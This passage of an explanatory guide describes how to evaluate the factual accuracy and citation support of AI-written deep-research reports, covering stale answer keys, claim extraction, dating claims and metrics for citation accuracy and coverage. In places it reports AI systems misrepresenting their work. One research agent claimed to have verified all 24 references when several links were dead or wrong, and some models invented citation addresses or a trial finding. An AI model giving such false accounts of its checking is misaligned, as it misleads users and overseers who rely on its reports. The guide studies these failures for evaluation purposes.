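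On 24% of the changeable questions in one of the tests, GPT-4o mini gave a current answer that the key marked as wrong. These figures are approximate because Jiang and colleagues found the current answers with an automatic search that was right in about 90% of the cases they reviewed. Even so, an old key clearly favours systems that repeat what they learned in training over those that are best at finding new information.

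Hu and colleagues met the same problem with newer tests. They took 144 questions from three existing sets and checked the answer keys while examining why models had failed. They kept the original keys for scoring, even where they later found mistakes. In their results, published in October 2026, changing knowledge caused 86% of the errors they found in the tests' reference material. The answer had changed in 76% of the errors, and the reference page no longer supported the answer in another 10%.

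These percentages are shares of the annotation errors, not of all answers. If 20 of the 144 questions had annotation errors, for example, changing knowledge would account for about 17 of them, or 12% of all the questions. Because the review started from answers marked as wrong, it would have missed any case in which a model received a point for giving the same outdated answer as the key. An archived copy of the reference page would have prevented the errors in the 10% group, but the 76% group needed an answer with a date attached.

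An evaluator can prevent such errors by putting the date in the question. "Who was PayPal's CEO on 10 February 2026?" will always have the same answer. But it tests whether a system can look up a past fact, which is easier than noticing that a fact has changed. To find stale claims, an evaluator needs to ask undated questions like "Who is PayPal's CEO?" and update the answer key when the answers change.

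*LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for financial questions. Each question, such as a request for a company's latest disclosed return on equity, has fixed wording and a small program that fetches the answer from a professional database. The programs run every day and save a dated answer key that nobody may alter afterwards. Every test result includes a reference to the key used to score it. If an answer is missing from that day's key, the scoring stops, because using the previous day's value could mark a correct answer as wrong. Over three days in the trial, 70% of the answers changed.

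Most research reports contain claims for which no such database exists. An evaluator can still write the key as a list of validity intervals, like the one for PayPal's CEOs, and look up the answer that was correct on the report date. The same key then works for reports from January and August, as long as someone adds new intervals when facts change.

Every addition or correction should produce a new numbered version of the test. If an evaluator corrects 6 answers in a key of 100 without changing the version number, a system that scored 80 could score anywhere from 74 to 86 with the same responses. Ahmed and colleagues use one fixed version of their 317 questions for all their published results. If official guidance changes again, they add the new source and its effective date to a later version and describe the change in a log. The old version stays available so that others can reproduce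 the original scores, but evaluators should not use it to judge new reports, for which its answers may be wrong.

### A record sheet

The evaluator can fill in most of this sheet on the day of the test. The example is for the hypothetical report of 10 February. An entry such as "not available" is better than a detail reconstructed in May.

| Record | Example |
| --- | --- |
| System, version and settings | Product name, model name, research mode on |
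| Full prompt and the date it states | Saved as a file; 10 February 2026 |
| Report date | 10 February 2026, 14:05–14:31 UTC |
| Search tool and type of evidence | Built-in search, live web |
| Queries and results | 31 queries, with time, rank, address, title and snippet for each result |
| Pages opened or cited | 42 pages: 39 archived the same day, 3 blocked |
| Source dates | Date shown on each page, and date of the content if different |
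| Question set and answer key | Version 1.2, with validity intervals and a change log |
| Evaluation date | 10 May 2026; all verdicts as of 10 February |
| Relevant changes since the report date | Lores became PayPal's CEO on 1 March |

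## Dividing a report into claims that can be checked

A checker needs a list of separate claims, but a report is continuous prose. Two evaluators who divide the same report differently can get very different error rates, even if they agree about every fact in it.

Suppose a report dated August 2026 has a section headed "Norvane Instruments" (a company invented for this example). The section says: "The company opened in 1998, has its head office in Leeds, took in £40 million in 2025 and has Maria Keller as chief executive. It would make an attractive partner." The first sentence cites the company's annual report. Everything in that sentence is correct except the claim about the chief executive, because Keller left in May 2026.

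### From text to a list

The evaluator starts by numbering the paragraphs and sentences, so that anyone can find a claim again in its context. For *DEER*, a test of expert-level research reports, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people list the claims in two reports, and they found 728. Language models then extracted claims from the same reports. They received the whole report as context but worked on only 10 or 20 sentences at a time, because models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. GPT-5-mini, working on 20 sentences at a time, found 91% of the claims on the human list, and GPT-5.2, working on 10, found 96%. Errors in the claims a model misses are not counted, because those claims are never checked.

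The next step is to remove text that makes no checkable claim. *DeepFact* includes headings, research questions, plans, speculation and opinions in this category. *DecMetrics* (2025) adds examples and hypothetical cases, because treating them as factual claims can unfairly lower a system's score. In the Norvane passage, this step removes "It would make an attractive partner".

Opinions can be hard to recognise. *DeepFact* classed the claim that China's Olympic success has been "remarkable" as unverifiable because the word is subjective. But when a report called one AI technique "the most promising approach" to scheduling under changing conditions, the paper's expert kept the sentence and marked it inconclusive, having found no authoritative survey that ranked the technique first. Keeping such sentences seems right for research reports, because an evaluator who drops every superlative as opinion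 will remove many exaggerated claims before anyone can check them.

The remaining claims must make sense on their own. The extractor must replace "the company" with "Norvane Instruments", a name it has to take from the heading. Because an extractor could add detail indefinitely, *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes treating missing context as a problem only if including it would change the verdict. By this test, "Lawson was first established in 1975", a claim that *DeepFact* re-examined, needs more context because it is true of the Japanese company, but the brand began with an American dairy store in 1939.

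### Keeping the date with the claim

*PASS-FC* (Zhuang, 2025) describes an automatic fact-checker that follows the usual rule for dating claims. It uses the date given in the claim, working out phrases such as "three years ago". If the claim gives no date, it uses the date for which the claim is being judged, which for a research report should be the report date. For example, in a check as of 21 December 2024, "Universal Studios features a Madagascar zone" refers to that day. The claim had once been true but was false by then, and a checker without the date could easily have accepted an old page as proof.

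This default date is wrong when a claim takes its date from an earlier sentence. Writers often give a date at the start of a paragraph and don't repeat it. Suppose a report from August 2026 says: "This was PayPal's position as of 2024. Alex Chriss is chief executive." An extractor that takes the second sentence alone produces "Alex Chriss is PayPal's chief executive". The checker then dates this claim to August 2026 and marks a correct historical claim as stale.

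An extractor can also apply a date to a claim it doesn't cover. If the same paragraph ends with "Chriss is still in charge", the word "still" refers to August 2026, and dating the claim to 2024 would hide that it is stale. The extractor therefore has to check headings, captions and opening sentences for dates, and check each sentence for words that shift the time back to the present. If the time remains unclear, the claim belongs in the undated class.

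Splitting a single sentence can also separate a fact from its date. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compares three ways to divide the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." The tool RefChecker produces three claims: France has 64.5 million people, this figure dates from 2026, and it excludes the overseas departments. The first claim now has no date and no longer excludes the overseas departments. VeriScore keeps everything in one claim. *TriQua*'s own method stores the population as the main fact and attaches the year and the exclusion as labelled conditions, which stay with the fact while the system searches for evidence and checks it.

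*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) instructs the model that extracts claims to preserve times, numbers, places, comparisons, negations and attributions. Dropping an attribution can hide an error. In an example from *DeepFact*, a report stated that a 2024 trial called PILLAR had found that 75% of US participants preferred an injection to daily pills for preventing HIV. The trial was still running, and the press release that the report cited did not mention it. Other studies had found similar preferences, so if the extractor shortens the sentence to "most participants prefer the injection", a checker may pass it and miss that the PILLAR finding was invented.

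### Repetitions and citations

Reports often give the same fact in the summary, the body and the conclusion. *Peerify* (2026), which checks claims in peer reviews, removes exact and near duplicates after extraction. Splitting a sentence into claims can also create repetition. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a sentence names the footballer Ronaldo's club, Corinthians, and two trophies he won there. Their tool may attach the club to each trophy, turning three pieces of information into four, so it counts the repeated piece only once in its score. *DnDScore* (2024) warns that repeated context can inflate a score. It gives the checker both the short claim and a fuller version, and indicates which part to judge.

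The evaluator should merge two claims only if they agree on the figure, the time and the conditions. The merged entry should record where each mention appears and what it cites, because one mention may cite a good source and another a bad one. How repetitions affect a report's total is a separate scoring decision.

Each claim then needs a link to its source. When a sentence has several citations, *RefVerifier* (2026) assigns each citation only the words it is meant to support. If a sentence cites one paper for a system's accuracy and another for its speed, the first citation should not fail the check because its paper leaves out the speed.

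Many claims have no citation of their own because the writer cited the source a sentence or a page earlier. Han and colleagues sort claims into six types, shown here with their own examples, some shortened.

| Type | Where the support is | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Citation in the same sentence | "Multi-junction solar cells achieve efficiencies above 45%", with a citation |
| B | Citation elsewhere in the same paragraph or section | "This efficiency improvement is due to the layered structure" |
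| C | Citation in an earlier paragraph or section | "These findings confirm the results of earlier solar-cell studies" |
| D | None needed: the report describes itself | "This paper reviewed recent advances in solar technology" |
| E | None needed: common knowledge or the writer's own result | "Photosynthesis converts light energy into chemical energy" |
| F | Needed, but missing | "These panels can last for 50 years" |

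For claims of types B and C, a language model finds the earlier sentence that the claim depends on, and the claim inherits that sentence's citations. Han and colleagues call this back-tracking. In the reports they examined, only 62.5% of the claims of types A to C had their own citation. Back-tracking raised the share that could be checked against a source to about 91%, after allowing for its mistakes.

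On 131 claims of types B and C, about 71% of the citations the method chose were correct, and it found 74% of the correct ones. A simpler method, collecting every citation near the claim, found up to 93% of the correct ones, but then only 56% of the citations it collected were correct. An inherited citation is only a candidate, and the claim still fails if the cited page does not support it. Choosing the wrong citation can therefore make a well-founded claim look unsupported.

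The *DEER* factuality score covers only claims of types A to C. Suppose a report has 60 such claims, 54 of them supported, and another 40 claims of type F. Its factuality score is 90%, even though 40 of its 100 claims have not been checked. A separate coverage measure falls, but readers who see only the factuality score won't know that. Type F may well include many of the claims that a model wrote from its training data, which are especially likely to be out of date.

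Type E carries a similar risk. "China is the most populous country" was common knowledge for decades, so an extractor could easily class it as needing no citation. *DEER* would then leave it unchecked and count it as valid information. To find stale claims, an evaluator should check claims of types E and F against independent evidence.

### Single facts or whole sentences

After these steps, the Norvane passage yields four claims, all linked to the annual report.

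| Claim | Time meant | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norvane Instruments opened in 1998 | 1998 | True |
| Norvane Instruments has its head office in Leeds | August 2026 | True |
| Norvane Instruments took in £40 million in 2025 | 2025 | True |
| Maria Keller is chief executive of Norvane Instruments | August 2026 | Stale |

If a sentence contains four facts and one is wrong, the error rate is 25% when the evaluator counts each fact as a claim, but 100% when the evaluator treats the whole sentence as one claim.

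Counting small facts became the usual method after Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023. According to Liu and colleagues, FActScore divides a text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and scores the text by the share that the evidence supports. In 2024 Wei and colleagues published SAFE, which also replaces pronouns and vague references, then searches Google for evidence on each fact. SAFE also sets a target number of facts and lowers the score of answers that fall short, because an answer could otherwise score well by saying little. Song and colleagues published VeriScore the same year. It extracts only claims that evidence could settle and keeps their details of time and place.

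An atomic fact has no agreed size. "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", an example in *Molecular Facts* (2024), can be one fact or three (that she won a medal, where, and when). *Molecular Facts* also reports a comparison by Wanner and colleagues in which the average number of facts per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the method. The number of facts extracted affects the error rate. If an extractor adds "Norvane Instruments is a company" and "Norvane Instruments has a chief executive" to the list above, the rate falls from 25% to 17%, even though the passage is unchanged.

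*DeepFact* keeps each sentence as written and has the checker read it in the context of the whole report. If a reliable source contradicts any part of the sentence, and no equally strong source supports that part, the whole sentence counts as contradicted. Otherwise, the sentence is inconclusive if any part is inconclusive, and supported only if every part is supported. The researchers chose this method to avoid mistakes in splitting sentences, and so that future checkers could use the same test however they divide text. The first reason is strong because *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that would guarantee that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

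The weakness of checking whole sentences is that the error rate depends on how the errors are distributed among them. Suppose a report has 25 sentences with four facts each, and 10 of the 100 facts are wrong. The error rate by fact is 10%. The error rate by sentence is 12% if the errors fall in three sentences and 40% if they fall in ten.

When reports are scored by sentence, a system that writes dense sentences will look less reliable than one that writes short ones, even if their facts are equally good. If each fact has a probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, a sentence with *k* facts contains an error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 10%, that is 19% for sentences of two facts and 34% for sentences of four.

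*TriQua* tries to compromise by giving partial credit. If a report gives the right population figure for France but the wrong year, VeriScore counts the statement as one failed claim, while *TriQua* counts two of its three parts as correct. In a test on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, with the largest Qwen model as checker, *TriQua* scores differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore. The gain is small, and the human scores also counted small facts, which favours tools that do the same. Partial credit also works poorly for out-of-date claims, because an old figure given with a new year is wrong only in its date and would still earn most of the credit.

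In research reports, it makes sense to split sentences into claims but keep each claim's original text and position. Only the split list shows that the claim about the chief executive in the Norvane sentence is out of date. Zhan and colleagues have a sensible rule to limit the harm from splitting: split only parts that are truly parallel and independent. Evaluators can then publish both the claim rate and the sentence rate, since they can calculate the sentence rate from the verdicts on the parts.

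### Numeric and descriptive claims

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the claims in AI-written investment reports by what a checker has to look up. Numeric claims depend on an explicit value, such as a price, percentage, count or date, for a particular entity and period. Descriptive claims depend mainly on other facts, such as a company's legal status or a change of policy.

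In one set of reports, OpenAI's system averaged 18.7 numeric claims and 4.8 descriptive claims per report. The cited sources supported 84.9% of its numeric claims and 89.4% of its descriptive ones. For Grok, the rates were 50.2% and 61.9%. Haque and colleagues call these rates "factuality", but the rates measure citation support. In this set, sources supported descriptive claims more often than numeric ones for all four systems. In a second set, which used a different report format, sources supported Perplexity's numeric claims slightly more often than its descriptive ones.

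Because about four-fifths of the claims are numeric, the overall rate mostly reflects how well a system copies numbers. This can hide problems with out-of-date claims. A revenue figure usually comes with its year, but descriptive claims such as "Keller is chief executive" or "the drug has approval" often have no date and can suddenly stop being true. The boundary between numeric and descriptive claims depends on wording. For example, "Lores is PayPal's CEO" is descriptive, but "Lores became PayPal's CEO on 1 March 2026" contains a date and could count as numeric. Separate rates for the two types are useful only if evaluators apply the same rule to every report.

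### Errors that claim counts miss

A report can mislead without containing a false claim. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions between AI models, counts a set of true facts as misleading if omissions, framing, emphasis or a mistaken idea of cause would give readers a significantly wrong understanding of an event. It notes that losing caveats or counterevidence can have this effect even when many of the facts remain. For example, a report might spend three paragraphs on a small trial in which a drug worked and half a sentence on a large one in which it failed. Every claim would pass a fact-check, but readers would probably conclude that the drug works.

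Checking a report claim by claim catches only some faulty reasoning. Suppose a report states that Norvane's revenue rose by 10% in 2025 because Keller had become chief executive that January. If the extractor returns only the appointment and the increase, both claims may be true, and the unsupported explanation goes unchecked. *Distill and Align Decomposition* reduces this risk by instructing the model to list causal and other relationships before it splits the sentence, so the causal link can become a separate claim. But if the report only places the two facts side by side and lets the reader infer the connection, it contains no causal statement to extract.

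*CompareDR* (2026) maps the argument of a whole report. It links each conclusion to the claims offered to support it and records whether each claim is necessary or only helpful. The map doesn't show whether the claims are true or the reasoning is good. Combined with verdicts on individual claims, it could show that a recommendation depends on an out-of-date fact, which would make that one error more serious than several wrong founding years.

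Omissions require a different approach, because no sentence in the report corresponds to them. In *DEER*, experts list what an adequate report on each task should cover, and a language model checks the report against that list. To catch out-of-date reports, an evaluator could add recent changes to the list, such as a new law or the failure of a large trial. A report that left them out would then lose marks even if every claim in it were true.

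## Checking claims against the sources the report cites

Once each claim is linked to its source, a checker can open the source and see whether it contains what the report attributes to it. This tests citation support but does not establish whether the claim is true. It takes less work than other ways of checking a long report because the report supplies the evidence, so nobody has to search for it.

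### From the link to the passage

The checker tests, in order, whether the link opens, whether the page is about the subject of the claim, and whether the page states the claim.

A link can fail because the page has disappeared, the website blocks automated visitors, or the model made up the address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* uses the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to distinguish invented addresses from lost pages. The study calls a dead address "stale" if it has an archived copy, which shows that the page once existed, and counts it as hallucinated if it has none. Of the addresses that OpenAI's deep research system cited, 10.1% did not open, but only 3.5% also lacked an archived copy. For Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, the figures were 18.5% and 13.3%. A stale address in this sense is different from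 an out-of-date claim, since a dead page may have been correct and a working one may be out of date.

The study describes its rates of hallucinated addresses as lower bounds, but gaps in the archive inflate them, because a real page that the archive never saved will look invented once it is gone. Websites also often block automated visitors with the error code 403, but an audit with a full browser found that 99.7% of such pages were live. In one set of questions, 6.6% to 17.0% of the addresses returned this code, depending on the model, and most of them belonged to academic publishers. A checker who counted these links as dead would penalise the systems that cite journals most often.

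Working links are also easy to achieve. When GPT-5.1 could run the study's link checker on its own citations, the share that failed to open fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, but a page that opens may still not support the claim. A system's statement that it has checked its references is even weaker evidence. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes a case from *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) in which a system listed 24 references and said it had verified them all. Several links were dead, and others led to reviews instead of original research.

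The second step, checking the topic, catches only gross mismatches. For example, the annual report of Norvane Instruments is on topic for any claim about Norvane, true or false. In the third step, the checker has to find the relevant passage and compare its names, numbers, dates and qualifications with those in the claim.

Many studies record the result as a pass or a fail. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training research agents, uses three levels. The judge splits the claim into its parts and gives 2 points if the sources support every part, 1 if they support only some, and 0 if they support none. Suppose a report states that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million, and cites one page for the launch and another for the money. *Dr.Credit* uses the same prompt to judge the pages singly and together, so this claim gets 1 point with either page alone and 2 with both. A checker who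 tests each page separately and requires full support will record two failures, even though the pages together support the whole claim.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, scored citations on five levels because a claim can drop an important qualification or reverse a source's meaning without being entirely invented. They examined 761,495 citations in shorter answers from ten models with web search, and 30.6% scored in the bottom two levels. Most citations were either fully supported or fully fabricated, so a pass-or-fail test would have lost less detail than one might expect. However, they could retrieve only 58.3% of the cited web addresses, and the failures were concentrated among forums and question-and-answer sites, so the pages a checker can read are not a random sample of those a system cites.

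### Silence and contradiction

A cited page can fail to support a claim by contradicting it or by not mentioning it. Haque and colleagues give an example of each from AI-written investment reports. One report stated that the UK competition authority closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but the cited page dates the closure to 3 November. Another stated that Amazon had about 10.6 billion shares outstanding, which other evidence supports, but cited an article that does not mention the share count. In a third case, a report gave the correct value of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys, about $35 billion, but cited a press release at an address that had never existed.

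Haque and colleagues present all three examples as failures of verification, and they define their hallucination rate as the share of claims that are not present in the given citations. But only the first example gives any reason to think the claim is false. The other two are true claims with bad citations. A reader who takes "hallucination rate" to mean the share of false claims will overestimate that share.

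Contradictions and omissions are worth recording separately, partly because the distinction helps decide what to check next. If the cited page contradicts the claim, that suggests one of them is wrong. If the page doesn't address the claim, that suggests the model took it from elsewhere, perhaps another page or its training. When *CompareDR* verifies an important claim, it checks the cited pages first, then runs a limited search for other evidence if necessary.

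### Citation accuracy and citation coverage

Two formulas turn these verdicts into rates. Let *P* be the number of claim–citation pairs whose cited page the checker could read, and *S* the number of those pairs in which the page supports the claim. Let *N* be the number of claims that need a source, and *C* the number of those claims with at least one supporting citation.

Citation accuracy = *S* / *P*

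Citation coverage = *C* / *N*

Accuracy is a measure of the citations, not of the report as a whole, which is what coverage measures. Suppose a report makes 100 claims that need a source, and each has at most one citation.

| Result of the check | Claims |
| --- | --- |
| The page supports the claim | 52 |
| The page contradicts the claim | 4 |
| The page is silent | 14 |
| The page does not open | 10 |
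| The claim has no citation | 20 |

Citation accuracy is 52 out of 70, or 74%, and coverage is 52%. Accuracy would be 65% if the 10 unreadable pages counted as failures and 78% if they all supported their claims, so evaluators should always publish the number of unreadable pages. A system can also inflate accuracy by leaving out citations. Dropping the 14 citations to pages that don't address the claim would raise it to 93% without changing coverage or any sentence in the report.

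Haque and colleagues' results depend heavily on how unreadable pages are counted. They divide claims into three groups whose shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding. The factuality rate is the share that the cited sources support. The non-verification rate covers claims whose links are inaccessible, too general (such as a link to a home page) or dynamic, with content that keeps changing. The hallucination rate covers the rest. The boundary between the last two groups is not entirely firm, because the paper gives the invented press-release address as an example of hallucination even though it is also an inaccessible link.

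| System | Factuality | Hallucination | Non-verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, first format | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| OpenAI, second format | 83.0% | 10.8% | 6.1% |
| Gemini, first format | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% |
| Gemini, second format | 45.0% | 11.7% | 43.3% |

The two formats imitate the reports of two financial firms. Gemini's factuality rate is much lower in the second format because it cited pages that the checker could use less often. The cited pages supported about 80% of the claims that could be checked in the first format and about 79% in the second. Citing unusable pages is a real fault, since readers cannot use those links either, but it is a different fault from misreporting sources.

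*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025; distinct from the similarly named test by Bosse and colleagues) introduced a citation measure that several later studies have adopted or adapted. A language model extracts pairs of statements and web addresses, and merges pairs that give the same fact from the same page. A second step fetches the page, and the model decides whether it supports the statement. In a check of 100 pairs, the model agreed with human annotators on 96% of the pairs they judged supported and 92% of those they judged unsupported. The measure has no separate verdict for pages that contradict the statement.

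Du and colleagues calculate accuracy for each task and then average over the tasks, scoring a report with no citations as zero. This gives a short report as much weight as a long one. If one report has 10 citations, all supported, and another has 90, of which 45 are supported, the average is 75%, although only 55% of all the citations are supported. Du and colleagues also count the supported citations per report, which they call effective citations. Gemini had 111 of these at an accuracy of 81.4%, while Perplexity had 31 at 90.2%. The count is higher for systems that supply more supported material, but it doesn't measure coverage because it leaves out the number of unsupported claims in the report.

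A more thorough method compares every statement with every source in the report's list, whether or not the statement cites it. *DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, uses two tables, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The first marks the sources that each statement cites, and the second marks the sources that support it. In the paper's illustration, the answer contains 7 citations, of which 4 are correct, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The second table has 10 marks, 4 of which match citations in the answer, so "citation thoroughness" is 4/10, or 40%.

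Thoroughness differs from coverage. If three sources support a statement and the report cites one of them, the statement is fully covered, but its thoroughness is a third. The second table is most useful for finding statements that cite the wrong source when another listed source supports them. It also shows which statements no listed source supports. But the table takes a lot of work to complete, because a report with 140 statements and 18 sources needs 2,520 judgements.

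In results from August 2025, 58.0% of the citations by Perplexity's deep research mode were accurate, but 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support in any listed source. Both figures are possible because Perplexity supplied only about one citation for every five statements. For GPT-5's deep research mode, 79.1% of citations were accurate and 12.5% of relevant statements had no support. All these figures exclude the roughly 15% of web addresses that the software could not read. They also depend on a judge whose verdicts correlated at only 0.62 with human verdicts in a sample of 100, so small differences between systems mean little.

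### Working links and unsupported claims

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applied the three-step check to 14 models. Each model worked as a research agent, searching the web and writing reports with citations. The questions came from *DeepResearch Bench* and BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. A conventional program extracted the citations, so that step is exactly repeatable. Language models judged the topic and the facts. The ranges below group the models by developer.

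| Models | Produced a cited report | Link opens | Page on topic | Passes fact check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (5) | 83–97% | 97–99% | 84–96% | 52–77% |
| OpenAI (4) | 100% | 97–100% | 87–94% | 39–59% |
| Google (2) | 90–100% | 94–95% | 81–83% | 45–49% |
| Open-source (3) | 17–40% | 81–100% | 61–69% | 24–51% |

For the 11 models from the three large companies, links worked for over 94% of citations, but only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) passed the fact check. A reader who clicks on a citation will therefore usually find a page on the right subject, but may well not find the claim there.

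A citation passes the "fact check" only if the cited page supports the claim or is consistent with it, and fails if the claim is contradicted, absent or uncertain. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, so the judge did not find support on the cited page in 52.3% of cases, but this does not show how many of those claims were false. The pipeline runs all three checks on every citation, so a page that does not load presumably also fails the fact check. This could affect the scores of the open-source models, two of which had more than 15% of their links fail.

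The program's rule for assigning citations to sentences probably lowers the scores further. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every earlier uncited sentence in that passage. Some writers do use citations this way, but the uncited sentences may also contain background, the model's own inferences, or facts from elsewhere. Suppose 48 of 60 sentences with their own citations pass, but only 10 of 40 sentences with inherited citations do. The score is then 58%, compared with 80% for the directly cited sentences alone. Even Han and colleagues' back-tracking, a more careful method, chose the wrong citation in about 29% of cases. Publishing separate scores for direct and inherited citations would show how much this rule affects the result.

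The scores may also depend on how much of each page the judge reads. The relevance judge sees only 5,000 characters, or about 800 English words, which is usually enough to identify a topic but covers little of an annual report. Onweller and colleagues give no such limit for the fact-check judge, which they describe as examining the retrieved source content. If the same limit applied, that judge would mark any claim from further down a long page as absent, and the low scores would partly reflect the length of the sources. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the fact-check judge by manually reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they do not report how often it agreed with people.

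The number of questions is uncertain too. The paper reports 130, but all 14 success rates are multiples of one thirtieth. For example, 83.3% is 25 out of 30, and no whole number out of 130 gives that percentage. Each model probably answered 30 questions. If so, Pixtral Large's 16.7% success rate means that its scores come from just five reports.

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as running a search or opening a page. The table gives the share of citations that passed the fact check.

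| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The share of links that worked and the share of pages on the right topic both stayed above 92% throughout. The paper says the fact-check score fell by about 42% on average, but this figure is in percentage points. It is the average of a 62-point fall for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point fall for Claude, which are 79% and 28% of their starting scores.

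Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model with more sources to combine is more likely to mix up their facts. Claude's fairly steady decline fits this explanation better than GPT-5.4's does, because 53 of the 62 points GPT-5.4 lost came in two steps, from 2 to 10 calls and from 100 to 150. Its score fell by only 9 points between 10 and 100 calls.

Small samples may explain some of this unevenness. The percentages match small whole-number counts, such as 11 out of 14 for GPT-5.4 with 2 calls, and 29 out of 39 and 30 out of 49 for Claude with 10 and 50 calls, though multiples of these counts would also match. If the first score does come from 14 citations, even a random sample of that size would leave the true rate anywhere between about 52% and 92%. The main test raises another doubt. The paper reports 73 to 211 tool calls for the leading models there,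 and if those are calls per report, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% with at least 73 calls, better than it did with 10 calls in the second test.

The rule for inherited citations could instead explain the drop in score. Reports based on more searches may well be longer, with more uncited sentences before each citation, which would lower the score even if the model reported its sources just as carefully. Repeating the experiment with only direct citations and a fixed report length would help separate the two effects. The experiment is good evidence that more searching does not by itself improve citation support, but weaker evidence that it causes the models to misreport what they read.

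### Accurate citations of outdated pages

Suppose a report from August 2026 states that Alex Chriss is PayPal's CEO and cites a profile from 2025. The link opens, the page is about PayPal's management, and it states that Chriss is CEO. The citation passes all three steps, but the claim is out of date. Something similar happened in Walters and colleagues' test, where the model cited an outdated article on PayPal's own website.

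A better judge would not solve the problem if its instructions exclude the evidence it needs. *Dr.Credit* instructs its citation judge to use only the supplied text and to disregard the source's authority. These rules are sensible for measuring citation support, but they prevent the judge from detecting that Chriss has left.

Checking the quality of the sources helps only a little. Seo and colleagues also rated whether each type of source suited the subject, so a medical claim citing a personal blog would score badly. They found that 27.1% of citations came from unsuitable sources. GPT-5 used unsuitable sources for only 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented the source in 42.3%, while Claude Haiku used unsuitable sources for 30.1% and misrepresented the source in 12.3%. The outdated PayPal article would probably have scored well, because a company's own website is normally a suitable source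 for the name of its CEO. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds that no current benchmark covers the whole chain from the claim through the citation and the passage to the reliability of the source.

A profile from 2025 does not strictly support a claim about August 2026, but failing every claim on those grounds would reject many true ones. Suppose that 30 of the 52 supported claims in the earlier example describe the present and cite pages that are several months old, and that 6 of them are stale. Passing all 30 gives a citation accuracy of 74%, while failing all 30 gives 31% and rejects 24 true claims to catch the 6 stale ones. Recording the verdict as "supported as of" a certain date is more useful. The accuracy figure can stay at 74%, and the evaluator has a list of 30 claims to check against newer evidence.

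To fill in that date, the checker has to look for several dates on the page, because they can differ.

| Date | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Date shown on the page | When the site published or republished the page, as with a 2025 profile that it dates July 2026 |
| Date of the last update | That something changed, though perhaps only a link or a spelling mistake |
| Source date | When someone wrote the relevant passage |
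| Time the passage describes | That a page from March 2026 gives figures for 2025 |
| Date a change takes effect | That an announcement of 3 February concerns a CEO who starts on 1 March |
| Date of the copy | Whether the checker is reading the page as it was when the system wrote the report |

A copy of the cited page from the report date matters most when the page changes constantly. If a report cites a live page of share prices, a checker who opens it a month later will find a different price and may conclude that the page contradicts the claim. Only the earlier copy can show whether the system read the page correctly. Without one, the checker should record that the citation can't be verified.

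A true claim can also fail this check if the cited page is out of date. If the August report had named Enrique Lores as CEO but cited the 2025 profile, the citation would have failed even though he was CEO.

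## Checking claims against independent evidence

A citation check can pass an outdated claim and fail a true one, so finding out which claims are true requires evidence from outside the report's citations. Outside evidence is also the only way to check uncited claims, which models often write by combining several documents. *DeepFact* adds that a cited source may itself be disputed, or may be the only study that agrees with the claim.

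The results of the two checks belong in separate columns. *CompareDR* instructs its checker to give one verdict on the citation and another on the fact, and only the report's own citations count towards the first. The checker may not use the report's text as evidence or treat a page it could not obtain as a contradiction. Under these rules, the Synopsys claim that Haque and colleagues examined fails the citation check because its citation was invented, but its price passes the factual check.

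### From claim to verdict

*DeepFact* includes a checker called DeepFact-Eval, which first reads the whole report to work out what a claim means. It then writes up to five search queries, finds documents through Google and has a language model summarise each one. A summary can omit the detail a claim depends on, so the checker next queries each document with specific questions. If the evidence is still insufficient, it can search a second time before returning a verdict with reasons.

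The queries should look for evidence against the claim as well as for it. A search for "PayPal CEO Alex Chriss" will mostly find pages from his time in the job, while "PayPal new CEO" should find the announcement that he had left. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) requires this two-sided search of a checker that chooses its own searches. The risk of one-sided evidence is greater for checkers that first have a model write an imaginary fact-check, then look for real pages that resemble it. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) tests this by comparing the pages retrieved using imaginary fact-checks that support the claim, refute it or cover both sides.

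A checker sometimes has to trace a claim back to its original source. In one of *DeepFact*'s examples, a report stated that some researchers had proposed training special models to grade long texts. DeepFact-Eval accepted this because the cited paper described an earlier study that way. A human expert checked the earlier study and found that it had used existing language models as judges, without training any. Tracing sources also shows when they aren't independent: five websites that repeat one press release count as one source. For a claim about the present, the checker also needs the most recent good source from before the report date, since an older one may be out of date.

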